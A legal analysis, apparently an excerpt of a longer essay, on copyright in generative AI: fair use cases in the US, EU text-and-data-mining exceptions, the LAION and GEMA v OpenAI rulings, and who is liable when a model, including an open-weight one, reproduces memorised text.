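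Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightholders, thinks developers of generative models have reason for concern (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of fair use and merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. An earlier post on the copyright scholar Matthew Sag's website, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), complained that Bibas did not properly explain why Ross's use was worse than plagiarism detection or the digitisation of libraries for text analysis, both of which courts had allowed.

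A university that publishes a model for studying postwar fiction has a much better case than Ross, since it doesn't sell novels or aim to replace them. Its case would be weaker if it trained a model on a commercial dictionary and released it as a free dictionary.

### Cases still open in late 2026

*Concord v. Anthropic* is the American case most like *GEMA v OpenAI*. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued in 2023 over song lyrics. Universal told the Copyright Office that the publishers had found 500 examples of Claude producing nearly identical text when simply asked for a song's lyrics. The court therefore has the evidence that was missing in *Bartz*.

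In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training on them and through Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). In August they cited Anthropic's statement that it had no particular need for their lyrics, and argued that it therefore had no justification for copying them (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026). This argument is too broad, because a developer could leave almost any single work out of its training data without noticing a difference. It is stronger against memorised lyrics, because a model has little need to store them in order to write new songs.

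Lee held a hearing on 21 October 2026 and did not rule that day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026). She suggested that "mash-up" lyrics, which mix elements of existing songs, might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Her interest in categories suggests that she may treat new lyrics and reproduced lyrics differently. A judge also dismissed the publishers' claims over another 20,000 songs that autumn, but the publishers may amend their complaint (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

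On 2 November 2026, The New York Times and other publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in their case against OpenAI and Microsoft. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and that several outside briefs attack the theory of market dilution. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the federal government told the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability. The government's view on training does not settle what should happen when a model reproduces an article.

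The models at issue in both disputes run as online services, so even a complete victory for Anthropic or OpenAI would not settle whether the publisher of an open-weight model may distribute its weights.

### Whether fair use extends to publishing the weights

Suppose a university buys 10,000 novels, scans them and trains a language model on them, and a court holds that this was fair use. Tests then show that the weights contain most of one famous book and scattered passages from many of the novels. The university wants to let anyone download the model.

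The Supreme Court's closest guidance is *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol had made a portrait of the musician Prince from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, and decades later his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Court judged the licence, not the making of the portrait, and held that the same copying may be fair for one purpose but not another. The Copyright Office concludes that different uses during the development and deployment of AI need separate consideration, which a novelist suing the university could cite. But it adds that training is rarely the ultimate purpose, so courts must also consider the overall use, and the university could cite this in its defence.

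The university's best argument is that publishing the model fulfils the purpose that made the training fair. It trained the model so that people could analyse and generate new text, which they can't do without the weights. The memorised passages are a by-product. On the amount taken, the court in *Authors Guild v. Google* considered how much text the public could access. If users can extract only isolated fragments of a novel, and only by entering the preceding page, they get little that could replace the book.

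The effect on the market also favours the university. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is roughly 280,000 times the size of a novel in plain text, so nobody would download the model to read a few paragraphs of *Sandman Slim*. If fair use covered models only while their developers kept them private, it would favour large companies that sell access over universities that let others inspect their work.

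The novelist can reply that the court in *Bartz* assumed the filter worked, but people who download open weights can run them without one. The older rulings on intermediate copying don't help the developer much either. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), companies copied console software to find out how it worked, but the products they sold did not contain the protected code, whereas a memorised chapter is part of the published model.

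She can also argue that the copying has no new purpose, because the passages in the weights are her own words and people can read them for the same reason they read the book. *Warhol* allows copying that is reasonably necessary for a new purpose, but the university's model learned from thousands of other novels without memorising them, which suggests that it didn't need to memorise hers. The Copyright Office quotes research suggesting that models are most useful when they memorise neither too much nor too little, so some memorisation may be necessary, but it is hard to see why a model would need to memorise most of one novel.

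*Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) is a precedent for the view that a database can be lawful for searching but not for every kind of access. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let its clients search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox did not challenge the search function on appeal, but the Second Circuit held that letting clients watch the clips was not fair use.

The university probably wins on the scattered passages and loses on the famous book. A few fragments that take thousands of attempts to extract do not compete with a novel, and a court that has already accepted the model's purpose has little reason to forbid them. If a user can get the rest of a book by entering its first line, the model is also a free copy of that book, whatever its other uses. Cases in between are much harder to predict. In *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a magazine's use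 of about 300 words from Gerald Ford's memoir was not fair use, but the magazine had printed them before the book was published and cost the publisher a sale.

A defendant has to prove fair use, so the university would need evidence of how much text people can extract, and good test results could win the case. Unlike in Britain, not knowing about a copy is no defence to distributing it. Testing still carries a risk, because if the results are bad and the university publishes anyway, a court could find that it infringed wilfully and award damages of up to $150,000 per work.

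Courts decide fair use separately for each work. The same file could therefore infringe the copyright in one novel and be lawful with respect to the other 9,999. The university would then have to retrain the model, find a way to remove that novel's passages, get permission or stop distributing the weights. Downloaders would need their own defence for the copies they had made.

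## What research exceptions allow before and after release

Fair use can excuse any kind of act, including publication, if a court finds that the four factors favour it. The European mining exceptions are narrower but easier to apply in advance, because they specify who may copy a text, for what purpose and on what conditions. A research team can check each stage of its project against them, and difficulties usually arise at the last stage, publication.

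Suppose a literature department at a German university wants to train a small language model on 2,000 postwar novels and publish the weights. It can rely on Article 3 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), which Germany implemented as section 60d of its Copyright Act, on Article 4, which became section 44b, or on both.

| | Article 3 (section 60d) | Article 4 (section 44b) |
|---|---|---|
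| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions; in Germany also individual non-commercial researchers | Anyone |
| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
| Can rightholders opt out? | No | Yes |
| Can a contract forbid the mining? | No | Yes |
| How long the copies may be kept | As long as research or verification requires, in secure storage | As long as the mining requires |
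| Offering the copies to the public | Not covered | Not covered |

### Who qualifies

A research organisation is a university, institute or other body whose main goal is scientific research, or teaching that involves research. It must also be not-for-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. Public libraries, museums and archives qualify as cultural heritage institutions.

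Companies can't use Article 3 for their own research, but they can help a university that does by supplying software and computers, or even by carrying out the analysis. The university loses the exception only if the company has a decisive influence over it, for example as a shareholder, and also gets preferential access to the results. A chip maker that lends a university processors in return for early access to the model has preferential access but probably no decisive influence, so the university would keep the exception.

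### Getting access

The exceptions apply only if the department already has lawful access to the novels. It has that access if the university library owns them or subscribes to them as e-books, or if they are freely available online. The department may scan printed copies.

Publishers can therefore still obstruct mining by controlling access. Szkalej (2025), in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining*, argues that the lawful access condition can restrict research by making the exception harder or even impossible to use. Once publishers have granted access, however, their contracts cannot override Article 3 of the directive, as ALLEA (2026), the federation of European academies, points out. If the library's e-book licence prohibits mining, the department may ignore that clause.

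The effect of such a clause is less certain when foreign law governs the contract. Stieper, in *Die Verwendung von Bibliotheksbeständen für das Training generativer KI*, a legal opinion written for the German Library Association, explains that mining in breach of the clause does not infringe copyright in Germany, whichever country's law governs the contract. A publisher might still claim damages for breach of contract under, say, New York law. Stieper thinks the German rule should prevail in that case too, but notes that scholars have hardly discussed the question.

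Publishers may also protect their servers with proportionate measures, such as checking users' IP addresses. If an e-book has copy protection, the department may not break it. Publishers are supposed to offer researchers a way to use the exception, and if they don't, the member state must intervene. Waiting for that could take much longer than scanning a printed copy.

Under Article 4, the department would also have to respect opt-outs. For texts online, an opt-out has to be machine-readable. For other texts, the directive allows rightsholders to opt out by contract or unilateral declaration, so a notice on a novel's copyright page may be enough. Such notices have no effect on mining under Article 3.

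### Copying, cleaning and training

Stieper reads section 60d as covering every copy needed for the analysis: scans, downloads, converted files, and the temporary copies a computer makes as it repeatedly processes the texts during training.

Cleaning is more contentious because it changes the text. The department might delete page headers, modernise spellings or hide words for the model to predict. Some German scholars argue that such changes adapt the work and so need the author's permission. They can cite a 2012 decision in the *Infopaq* litigation, in which the Court of Justice held that the exception for temporary copies does not cover copies that alter the work. Stieper answers that the temporary-copy exception, unlike the mining exceptions, applies only to copies with no economic significance of their own. He would allow any change that the analysis requires. This seems right, since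 the directive itself gives normalising data as an example of what happens during mining.

A more basic objection is that training a generative model isn't mining at all. According to Stieper, the German scholars Dornis and Stober argue that mining extracts what texts mean, whereas training exploits how their sentences are built. Stieper replies that literary scholars have long mined texts for this kind of information, such as to work out who wrote an anonymous novel. He also notes that the EU's AI Act mentions the mining exceptions in connection with training. Most German legal scholars agree with him, and Advocate General Szpunar took a similar view of Article 4 in November 2026.

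### Keeping and sharing the corpus

After training, the department may keep its scans under Article 3 for further research and to verify its results, provided it stores them securely. Member states may appoint trusted bodies to store them. Under Article 4 alone, the department would have to delete the scans once it had finished mining, and could no longer check its results against them.

The directive does not allow researchers to pass the scans on. Sharing them for joint research or peer review depends on an older exception in the InfoSoc Directive, which member states may choose to adopt. Germany lets non-commercial researchers give access to the corpus to a defined group of collaborators and to individual outsiders who check the quality of the research. Access must end when the joint work or review ends.

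Stieper stresses that this doesn't allow the department to offer the corpus to scholars in general, even for follow-up research. Someone who doubts the results five years later would have to obtain the 2,000 novels and rebuild the corpus.

The same restriction affects libraries that want to prepare collections for researchers elsewhere. In Stieper's view, a library may build a corpus for a specific project as the university's "extended arm" (*verlängerter Arm*), preferably under a written agreement on its purpose, size and duration, but not just in case somebody needs it later.

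### Kneschke v. LAION

The Hamburg courts have been more permissive about preparing data for others. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit association that publishes datasets for training image generators. In 2021, LAION downloaded pictures from a list of image addresses and used software to check whether each matched its description. One picture was a watermarked preview of Kneschke's photograph from a stock agency's website. LAION then published LAION-5B, a table of links and descriptions for 5.85 billion images. The table contained no pictures, and his lawsuit concerned only the download.

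The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It held that LAION had copied the photograph but that section 60d allowed the copying. Comparing a picture with its description counted as mining because it looks for a correlation between them. Building the dataset counted as scientific research, even though it produced no findings yet, because researchers could use it to gain knowledge later. LAION's purpose was non-commercial because it gave the dataset away, even though companies could use it too.

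Kneschke also relied on a chat in which one of LAION's founders had allegedly agreed to give a company early access to a smaller dataset in return for $5,000. The court did not decide whether this was preferential access. Even if it was, Kneschke had to prove that the company had a decisive influence on LAION, and he had not done so.

The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloads. The court was inclined to accept a notice in ordinary language as machine-readable, because AI can now interpret such notices, but it did not have to decide the question.

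The appeal court disagreed about the notice but reached the same result on 10 December 2025. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), the notice was not machine-readable when LAION downloaded the photograph, so section 44b also permitted the copy. The court confirmed that section 60d applied and described the work on the dataset as applied research. It allowed a further appeal, which was pending at the Federal Court of Justice in July 2026, according to *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*.

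The LAION case is good authority for publishing data that describe protected works without containing them. It offers much less guidance on weights because, as Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) makes clear, the judges did not have to decide whether a developer may train a generative model on the dataset. LAION also did not need an exception for what it published. If it had posted the 5.85 billion pictures themselves, neither section would have covered the upload.

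Stieper also doubts the regional court's reasoning on research. Article 3 covers copies made "in order to carry out" mining, which suggests that the person who copies must be planning a mining project, not just supplying copies for other people's projects. He thinks section 60d could apply to LAION only because it had itself used mining to make the dataset. If the Federal Court of Justice agrees with him, the result in *LAION* could stand, but a university that only scans novels for others to mine could not rely on section 60d.

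### Publishing the model

The department now wants to upload its weights. If the weights contain no protected expression, it needs no exception to do so, just as it needs none to publish word counts. Stieper adds that researchers may share a "knowledge graph", a structured record of the patterns they have found. They may also publish derived text formats from which they have removed all the original phrasing, structure and fictional elements.

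If the weights do contain protected expression, the mining exceptions offer little help. Stieper agrees with the Munich court that they don't cover memorised text, because it is a result of the analysis and not a copy that makes the analysis possible. (He is slower than the Munich court to find such a copy. If even an expert can't locate a work in the weights, and it reappears only unpredictably in response to certain prompts, he thinks they don't contain one.)

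Even if a court disagreed, the exceptions would cover only the copy in the weights, not the upload. Legislators almost certainly left out publication deliberately, because the same directive's exceptions for digital teaching and out-of-commerce works expressly cover making works available as well as copying them.

The department might argue that memorised passages are copies it may keep for research under Article 3. But Article 3 requires such copies to be stored securely, and it would be hard to describe an open repository as secure. At best, the department could keep the model on its own servers.

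Other exceptions don't help much either. Section 60c of the German Act allows researchers to share up to 15% of a work for non-commercial research, but only with a limited group. It might let the department give named colleagues a model that has memorised a few pages of a novel, though it would not cover a public download.

The exception for out-of-commerce works comes closer to allowing release. If a novel is no longer on sale and no collecting society can license it, a library that holds it permanently may put the whole text on a non-commercial website. Perhaps the library could also publish a model that contains passages from the novel. But the author can withdraw her book at any time, and while the library can easily take down a scanned novel, it would find it nearly impossible to withdraw weights that other people have downloaded. The large model repositories are also run by companies,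 so they may not count as non-commercial websites.

### Whether companies may use the model

Public funders often require researchers to release their models for commercial use as well. Lawyers disagree about whether researchers can still rely on Article 3 to train such a model.

For *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) conducted eight interviews with people at European projects and found that some projects relied on Article 3 and others on Article 4. PLLuM, a family of Polish models, was built entirely by research institutions, which could have used Article 3 but relied on Article 4 so that businesses could use the models. SOOFI, a German consortium led by an AI industry association, started with Article 3 and switched to Article 4 for similar reasons. OpenEuroLLM, whose EU funding requires it to allow commercial use, relies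 on Article 3, as does the Slovenian project GAMS.

Eight interviews are too few to show how common each choice is, and Drabczyk and Tarkowski say they want to defend and strengthen the research exception. But COMMUNIA (2026), an association that campaigns for the public domain, also concludes from the study that university lawyers often advise against using Article 3 for models that companies may use.

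This advice may be too cautious. The Kluwer Copyright Blog post *Article 3* argues that a research organisation may train a model under Article 3 and release it under an open-source licence, as long as the model contains none of the training works and the organisation doesn't commercialise it. The *LAION* rulings support the first part of this argument, because both courts considered it irrelevant that companies could use the dataset. An open release also gives every company access at the same time, so none gets preferential access.

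The ban on commercialising the model may be stricter than the directive. Article 3 requires the purpose to be scientific research but does not require the research to be non-commercial, and a research organisation may earn profits if it reinvests them. A university that charged companies for a licence and spent the money on research could therefore argue that it still qualified. This would be riskier in Germany, because only researchers with non-commercial purposes may share a corpus with their partners there.

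A serious counterargument starts from the directive's assumption that research mining will do authors little harm because Article 3 is limited to research bodies. That assumption becomes doubtful if any company can download the finished model and avoid the opt-outs that would have applied if it had trained the model itself. A rightholder could also argue that a project set up to supply industry with a model is product development, whoever carries it out. The European Copyright Society (2025) listed the commercial use of research-trained models among the questions that need further study.

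The outcome probably depends on the project's purpose when the copying took place. If the department trained its model to study postwar fiction, a company's later use of the weights does not make the copies unlawful. PLLuM had more reason for caution, since a ministry commissioned its models for officials and businesses as well as researchers.

Projects can reduce the risk by using Article 3 while also respecting opt-outs. OpenEuroLLM does this, and removed websites from some of its older data because their robots.txt files disallowed access. If a court later decided that Article 3 did not apply, the project could rely on Article 4 instead. A repository of climate publications does the same, so that nobody can challenge its status and "force us to reevaluate everything", as one interviewee put it. Respecting opt-outs makes the corpus smaller. For the 2,000 novels, it might mean leaving out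 every book whose publisher has reserved the right to mine it.

If the weights contain part of a novel, a company that downloads them needs its own permission or exception. It can't take over the university's scans, because the university may keep them only for research. A start-up founded by members of the department would have to build a new corpus under Article 4 to train the next version.

### Britain, Japan and the United States

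British law has had a mining exception since 2014, in section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research, and a contract can't override this right. Unlike in Germany, transferring the copy to anyone else without permission infringes copyright, so British researchers can't use the section to send a corpus to a partner. They also can't use it to train a model that they intend to license to companies. The ruling in *Getty Images v Stability AI* suggests that they may publish a model trained for genuine research if it contains no copy, but that ruling was under appeal in 2026.

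In December 2024 the British government proposed a wider exception that would also cover companies but let rightholders opt out. Authors and musicians strongly opposed it, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not change section 29A.

Japan's rule is much broader. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows people to use a work in any way they need to, as long as they don't aim to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. The article covers companies as well as universities. It also covers uses other than copying, so it can allow one developer to pass a training corpus to another. It does not apply to uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, such as copying a database that is on sale for data analysis.

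Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said in 2024 guidance that Article 30-4 does not apply if a developer trains a model with the aim of making it output protected expression, for instance by deliberately overfitting it to one author's novels, because part of the purpose is then enjoyment. According to the guidance, a trained model is not normally a copy of the works it was trained on, but if it is highly likely to produce text similar to one of them, a court might treat the model as a copy and order its destruction.

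The guidance doesn't bind Japanese courts. Its emphasis on high probability is closer to the test that Lemley and Cooper expect in the United States than to the Munich court's approach. The department's model would probably be safe in Japan if it reproduced a novel only rarely, but it would be at risk if a short prompt reliably produced a chapter.

The United States has no specific copyright exception for text and data mining, and it generally prohibits breaking copy protection even when the use of the work would be fair. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from this ban every three years, and since 2021 one of them has allowed researchers at non-profit universities to bypass the protection on e-books and films for mining. The university must own the copies or have a licence with no time limit, and must keep the corpus secure. Researchers may look at the text itself only to verify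 their findings. The current version, adopted in October 2024, also lets universities give researchers at other non-profit universities secure access to the corpus for their own projects. It runs until October 2027.

American scholars are better off on this point than German scholars, who must ask the publisher for a way around the digital lock and may not share a corpus for unrelated research. But the American exemption removes liability only for breaking the lock. Copying the texts, training the model and releasing it must all still qualify as fair use.

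### Proposals for reform in 2026

The EU directive required the European Commission to review it, but no earlier than 7 June 2026. Articles 3 and 4 had not changed by November, when Szpunar applied the 2019 text.

Researchers and campaigners have used the review to ask for more certainty. Drabczyk and Tarkowski want EU law to state that training counts as mining under both articles. They also propose a right to share data for scientific research, protection from copyright claims for researchers who act in good faith, and a public training corpus. According to the Kluwer post, new legislation is unnecessary and the Commission should simply confirm that Article 3 covers training by public-interest institutions.

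Either approach would make the earlier stages of a project safer, and a right to share data would let other scholars rerun the department's analysis without rebuilding its corpus. Neither would let the department offer the public a model that had memorised one of the novels. The EU would have to add an exception to the right of making available to permit that, and such an exception would be much harder to reconcile with the directive's assumption that research mining does authors little harm.

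## Who answers when a model reproduces protected text

An exception that covers the training of a model does not automatically cover the text it generates. Each answer that reproduces protected text is a new copy, and the person who causes it may have had nothing to do with the training. Guadamuz points out on TechnoLlama that most chatbots now search the web before they respond, so they may summarise an article that was never in the training data. He therefore wants courts to analyse training and output as separate acts.

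A rightholder who sues over an answer has to show that the generated text infringes and that the defendant is responsible for it.

### One passage, three answers

Suppose the novel about the harbour master continues for another sentence:

> The harbour master wound the clock, and the clock forgot the harbour. By morning the ferries had begun to leave at hours that did not exist, and he sold tickets for all of them.

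A model trained on the novel might produce any of these:

1. "The harbour master wound the clock, but the clock forgot the harbour. By morning the boats had begun to leave at hours that did not exist, and he sold tickets for each of them."
2. "Once the port's keeper had set his timepiece, it lost all memory of the port. At dawn the ferries sailed at times no dial could show, and he took money for every crossing."
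3. "A port official's clock goes wrong overnight, and the ferry timetable falls into confusion."

In the United States, a novelist who sues over a model's output must first prove copying, usually by showing that the defendant had access to her book and that chance can't explain the similarities. The book's presence in the training data is good evidence of access. She must then prove substantial similarity, meaning that the output takes more than a trivial amount of her protected expression. Courts disregard facts, ideas and stock phrases, and many then ask whether an ordinary reader would think the rest had been taken from her book.

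In *Mio and Konektra* (December 2025), two disputes about furniture, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a court must ask whether the creative elements of the original are recognisable in the later object. A similar overall impression is not enough. Under *Infopaq*, the creative elements of a text lie in the author's choice, sequence and combination of words.

The first answer changes three of the 34 words and would infringe in Europe unless an exception applied, such as the one for quotations in criticism or review. An American court would reach the same conclusion if the passage were a complete poem. But if it were two sentences from a novel of 100,000 words, the defendant could argue that the amount copied is trivial. European law does not take the length of the rest of the book into account.

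The second answer never copies more than two words in a row, so a search for matching text would miss it. It still takes the clock that loses its memory, the impossible departure times and the man who sells tickets anyway, in the same order. Judge Learned Hand explained in *Nichols v. Universal* (1930) that copyright can't be limited to the literal text, because a plagiarist could then escape by making trivial changes. By that reasoning, the paraphrase probably infringes if the passage is substantial enough. The result in Europe is less certain, because a court would have to find the author's creativity in the sequence of images, with almost none of her words left.

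The third answer does not infringe copyright in any country, because it reports what happens in the story without taking any of the details that make the passage original. A model may also imitate the author's deadpan style in a new story about a lighthouse and a barometer.

American and European copyright law differ most on very short fragments. American law rarely protects a phrase as short as "the clock forgot the harbour". A European court could protect those five words if it found them original, although it might well decide that they are too few.

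### The song lyrics in Munich

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, Munich Regional Court I ruled on the chatbot's answers as well as the weights. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), lists the prompts, in which GEMA's lawyers asked for a named song's lyrics, its chorus, and its first and second verses, and asked who had written the lyrics.

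They used the ordinary chatbot with GPT-4 and custom agents based on GPT-4o with web search switched off. Their instructions described the agents as lyrics experts who knew every song and could reproduce any of them correctly and completely. These instructions encourage the model to produce lyrics but don't supply any.

The model reproduced less of the lyrics than the publicity suggested. According to TechnoLlama, the longest extracts included 25 consecutive words of "36 Grad" and just over 70 words of "Über den Wolken". For some other songs, it reproduced as few as 15 words, mixed with invented ones. Guadamuz thinks the court was willing to treat very short reproductions as substantial. His criticism has some force for the 15-word extracts, where the result depends on how original those words are, but little for a 70-word extract, which may be a large part of the song.

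CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the court found the lyrics still recognisable despite the invented words, and held that the answers were both adaptations and reproductions. This fits the test that the Court of Justice adopted three weeks later in *Mio and Konektra*, which depends on what remains of the original. The injunction expressly covers partial and altered lyrics, so OpenAI could not comply merely by blocking exact matches. Each breach carries a fine of up to €250,000.

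The court found copies in two places: on users' devices and in the chat histories that OpenAI stores on its servers. It also held that OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public, because anyone with an internet connection could get them from the chatbot at any time. (The same claim failed against Suno, whose users could not count on getting a particular song.)

OpenAI also argued that rightholders had consented. The court answered that songwriters need not expect a model to reproduce their lyrics, especially when OpenAI described such reproduction as a rare error.

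### Why the provider was responsible

According to Euronews (2025), OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the lyrics because ChatGPT produces them only when asked. The court replied that OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained and operated the models, and was responsible for their architecture and for what they had memorised. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* quotes the court's conclusion that "the specific content of the outputs is generated by the language models".

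The German term for this is *Tatherrschaft*, control over the act. According to a summary at the head of the published judgment, control can pass to a user who provokes an output, but not to one who enters a simple prompt.

The court contrasted ChatGPT with an internet radio recorder, a service that records broadcasts for its customers. Guadamuz describes the traditional recorder as a neutral tool for private copying, while the court saw the chatbot as a commercial system that determines the content itself. He strongly disagrees with holding OpenAI responsible but gives no reasons in that post.

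There is a reasonable case for holding the user responsible. A user who types "What are the lyrics of 'Männer'?" wants a copy of a particular work and takes the final step towards getting it. American judges have given that step great weight. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that customers, not the cable company, made the recordings on the company's remote video recorders, because the customers pressed the button.

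But those customers were recording programmes that someone else had broadcast. Justice Scalia, dissenting in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), distinguished a copy shop, where the customers choose what to copy, from a video-on-demand service, which chooses the films it offers. A chatbot is like the copy shop if a user pastes in a poem and asks for it back, but closer to the video service if the poem comes from the weights, even though nobody at the company decided to offer that poem. The Munich court's conclusion is therefore sound when users ask simple questions, at least where one company trains the model and runs the chatbot.

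German courts have reached similar results in other fields. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, under competition law and personality rights, that accept a company's liability for its AI system's output to the public. A Munich court also treated Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, as Google's own words (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). That case was about false claims, so it supports the Munich view on who is responsible but not on what infringes.

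### The Advocate General's tests

In *Like Company v Google*, the text came from a website. When a user asks about current events, Gemini can search the web, retrieve an article and give its text to the model along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Szpunar considers the copies Gemini makes during this process separately from the answer the user reads.

According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, he says infringement of the reproduction right depends on two factors. One is whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by circumventing a paywall. The other is whether the answer only relates the facts or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Rijo reads these as alternatives, so either would be enough.

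Making available requires the publisher's expression to be sufficiently recognisable systematically in the answers to users' questions about the article, not just in one answer.

Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if the provider has not taken suitable measures to counter the use credibly and effectively. He also rejects Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly licensed chatbots to reuse them.

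The answer about dolphins in Lake Balaton probably doesn't meet his test. Like the ChatGPT lyrics, it contained invented details. Without those details, the lyrics still had recognisable lines, but the dolphin answer was mostly news, which anyone may report.

### What carries over to memorised text

Szpunar wrote his tests for articles that a chatbot retrieves live and for the press publishers' right. He warns against drawing overly broad conclusions from the opinion, according to Eleonora Rosati, a copyright scholar whose work on liability for outputs he cites (Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026)).

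The distinction between facts and expression applies as easily to text a model produces from its weights as to text it retrieves from a website. A reader can compare either with the original in the same way.

The requirement that the reader no longer needs the original shouldn't carry over to copyright in books. It suits the press publishers' right, which protects the investment in producing a publication, because a summary can undermine that investment by replacing a visit to the website. Two sentences from a novel don't replace the novel, but under *Infopaq* copying them can infringe the novelist's copyright if they are original. A developer who relied on Szpunar's wording could therefore publish a model that satisfied his test and still infringed in every answer.

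Unlawful access has no exact equivalent either, because a model that generates from its weights does not fetch anything when it answers. The closest comparison is how the developer obtained the book for training, which Szpunar deals with under the mining exception.

His requirement that expression be systematically recognisable would help with memorised text. A model that gives the lyrics to most users who ask for them would meet it. One that produces a matching passage once in a thousand attempts probably wouldn't, although each match could still be a reproduction.

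Under the rule on providers, a court could easily find that a news chatbot's use of articles is inherent in the business, because the chatbot works by retrieving and reusing them. But developers regard memorised passages as a defect, and a general chatbot would sell just as well without them. The first half of the rule would therefore rarely apply to memorised passages, except in services such as one that sells the lyrics of any song on request.

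At the hearing, Google's lawyer accepted that no one can completely rule out a statistical system reproducing existing text, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles, Hong reported for Courthouse News. A provider that accepts this risk could hardly claim that it had no reason to adopt safeguards.

The phrase "credibly and effectively" also appears in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), where the Court of Justice decided when video platforms are liable for what their users upload. A platform that takes proper measures can avoid liability for an infringing film it fails to catch. If the Court treats chatbots similarly, Szpunar's rule would be milder than the Munich ruling, which bases responsibility on control of the model. But there is good reason to expect more of a chatbot developer, who trained the model that produced the text, than of a video platform, which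 hosts other people's files.

### Prompts designed to extract text

Developers often object that claimants get infringing answers only by using prompts that no ordinary user would enter. OpenAI made this argument against the New York Times in February 2024, alleging that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the answers.

In Munich, OpenAI illustrated the point with a riddle. It gave the model thirteen small tasks, such as multiplying six by six or giving the surname of Manuel, the goalkeeper who won the 2014 World Cup with Germany (Neuer, which also means "new"). Together, the thirteen answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad".

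LG München I agreed that a user can provoke an output, but thought the riddle supported GEMA. The clues had to lead the model to the lyrics one word at a time, whereas GEMA had needed only a title. A model that had never encountered the songs could have solved the riddle just as well. A user who writes such a riddle supplies the lyrics through the clues, and it would be unfair to blame the developer for the output.

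Other engineered prompts, such as the instruction to repeat "book" forever, contain no protected text. How unusual such a prompt is hardly matters if the claim is about the model itself, but in a claim about the model's answers it affects how many infringing copies real users have received, and therefore the amount of damages.

A user who deliberately defeats a safeguard also takes over some of the control that the Munich court relied on. A provider could also argue under Szpunar's rule that a filter is credible even if a determined expert can get past it.

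A user may also supply the first half of a chapter and ask for the rest. As with a claim about the weights, a court should look only at the text the user didn't supply.

None of this gives much help to the publisher of open weights, because there is often no filter for the user to defeat.

### Four people and one open model

Suppose the literature department from the previous section publishes its model, which has memorised several pages of the harbour novel. A company offers the model through a website. A hobbyist downloads the weights, trains them further and posts a new version. A student runs that version on her laptop, and it outputs the memorised pages. The department, the company, the hobbyist and the student each control different things.

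| | Chose the novel for training | Sees the prompts | Can filter the answers | Can change the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department | Yes | No | No | Only in its own later versions |
| Hosting company | No | Yes, if it keeps them | Yes | Yes, in its own copy |
| Hobbyist | No, unless she added it again | No | No | Yes, before she posts them |
| Student | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in her own copy |

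Only some of the reasons the Munich court gave against OpenAI apply to the department. The department selected the novel and is responsible for the memorisation, but it doesn't run a chatbot or choose how the software picks each word. It would be a stretch to treat it as the person who makes the copy on the student's laptop. The novelist has a more direct claim in Germany anyway, since she can sue over the copy in the weights and its publication without relying on anything the model outputs.

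She might still argue that the department contributed to the student's infringement. In *Stichting Brein v Wullems* (2017), the Court of Justice held that the seller of a media player communicated films to the public, because he had installed links to pirate sites and advertised them. The ruling would be relevant if the department promoted its model as a way to read novels for free, but it applies poorly to a research model.

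Szpunar's demand for safeguards is hard to apply to open weights, because the department can't control the model's answers once someone has downloaded the file. A court could decide that the rule doesn't suit open weights, or it could look at the precautions the department took before publication. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models points towards the second approach. Developers who sign it promise safeguards against infringing outputs, even if other companies will run the model. For open-source models, they also promise to warn users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited, though a warning doesn't stop a model from reproducing pages by accident.

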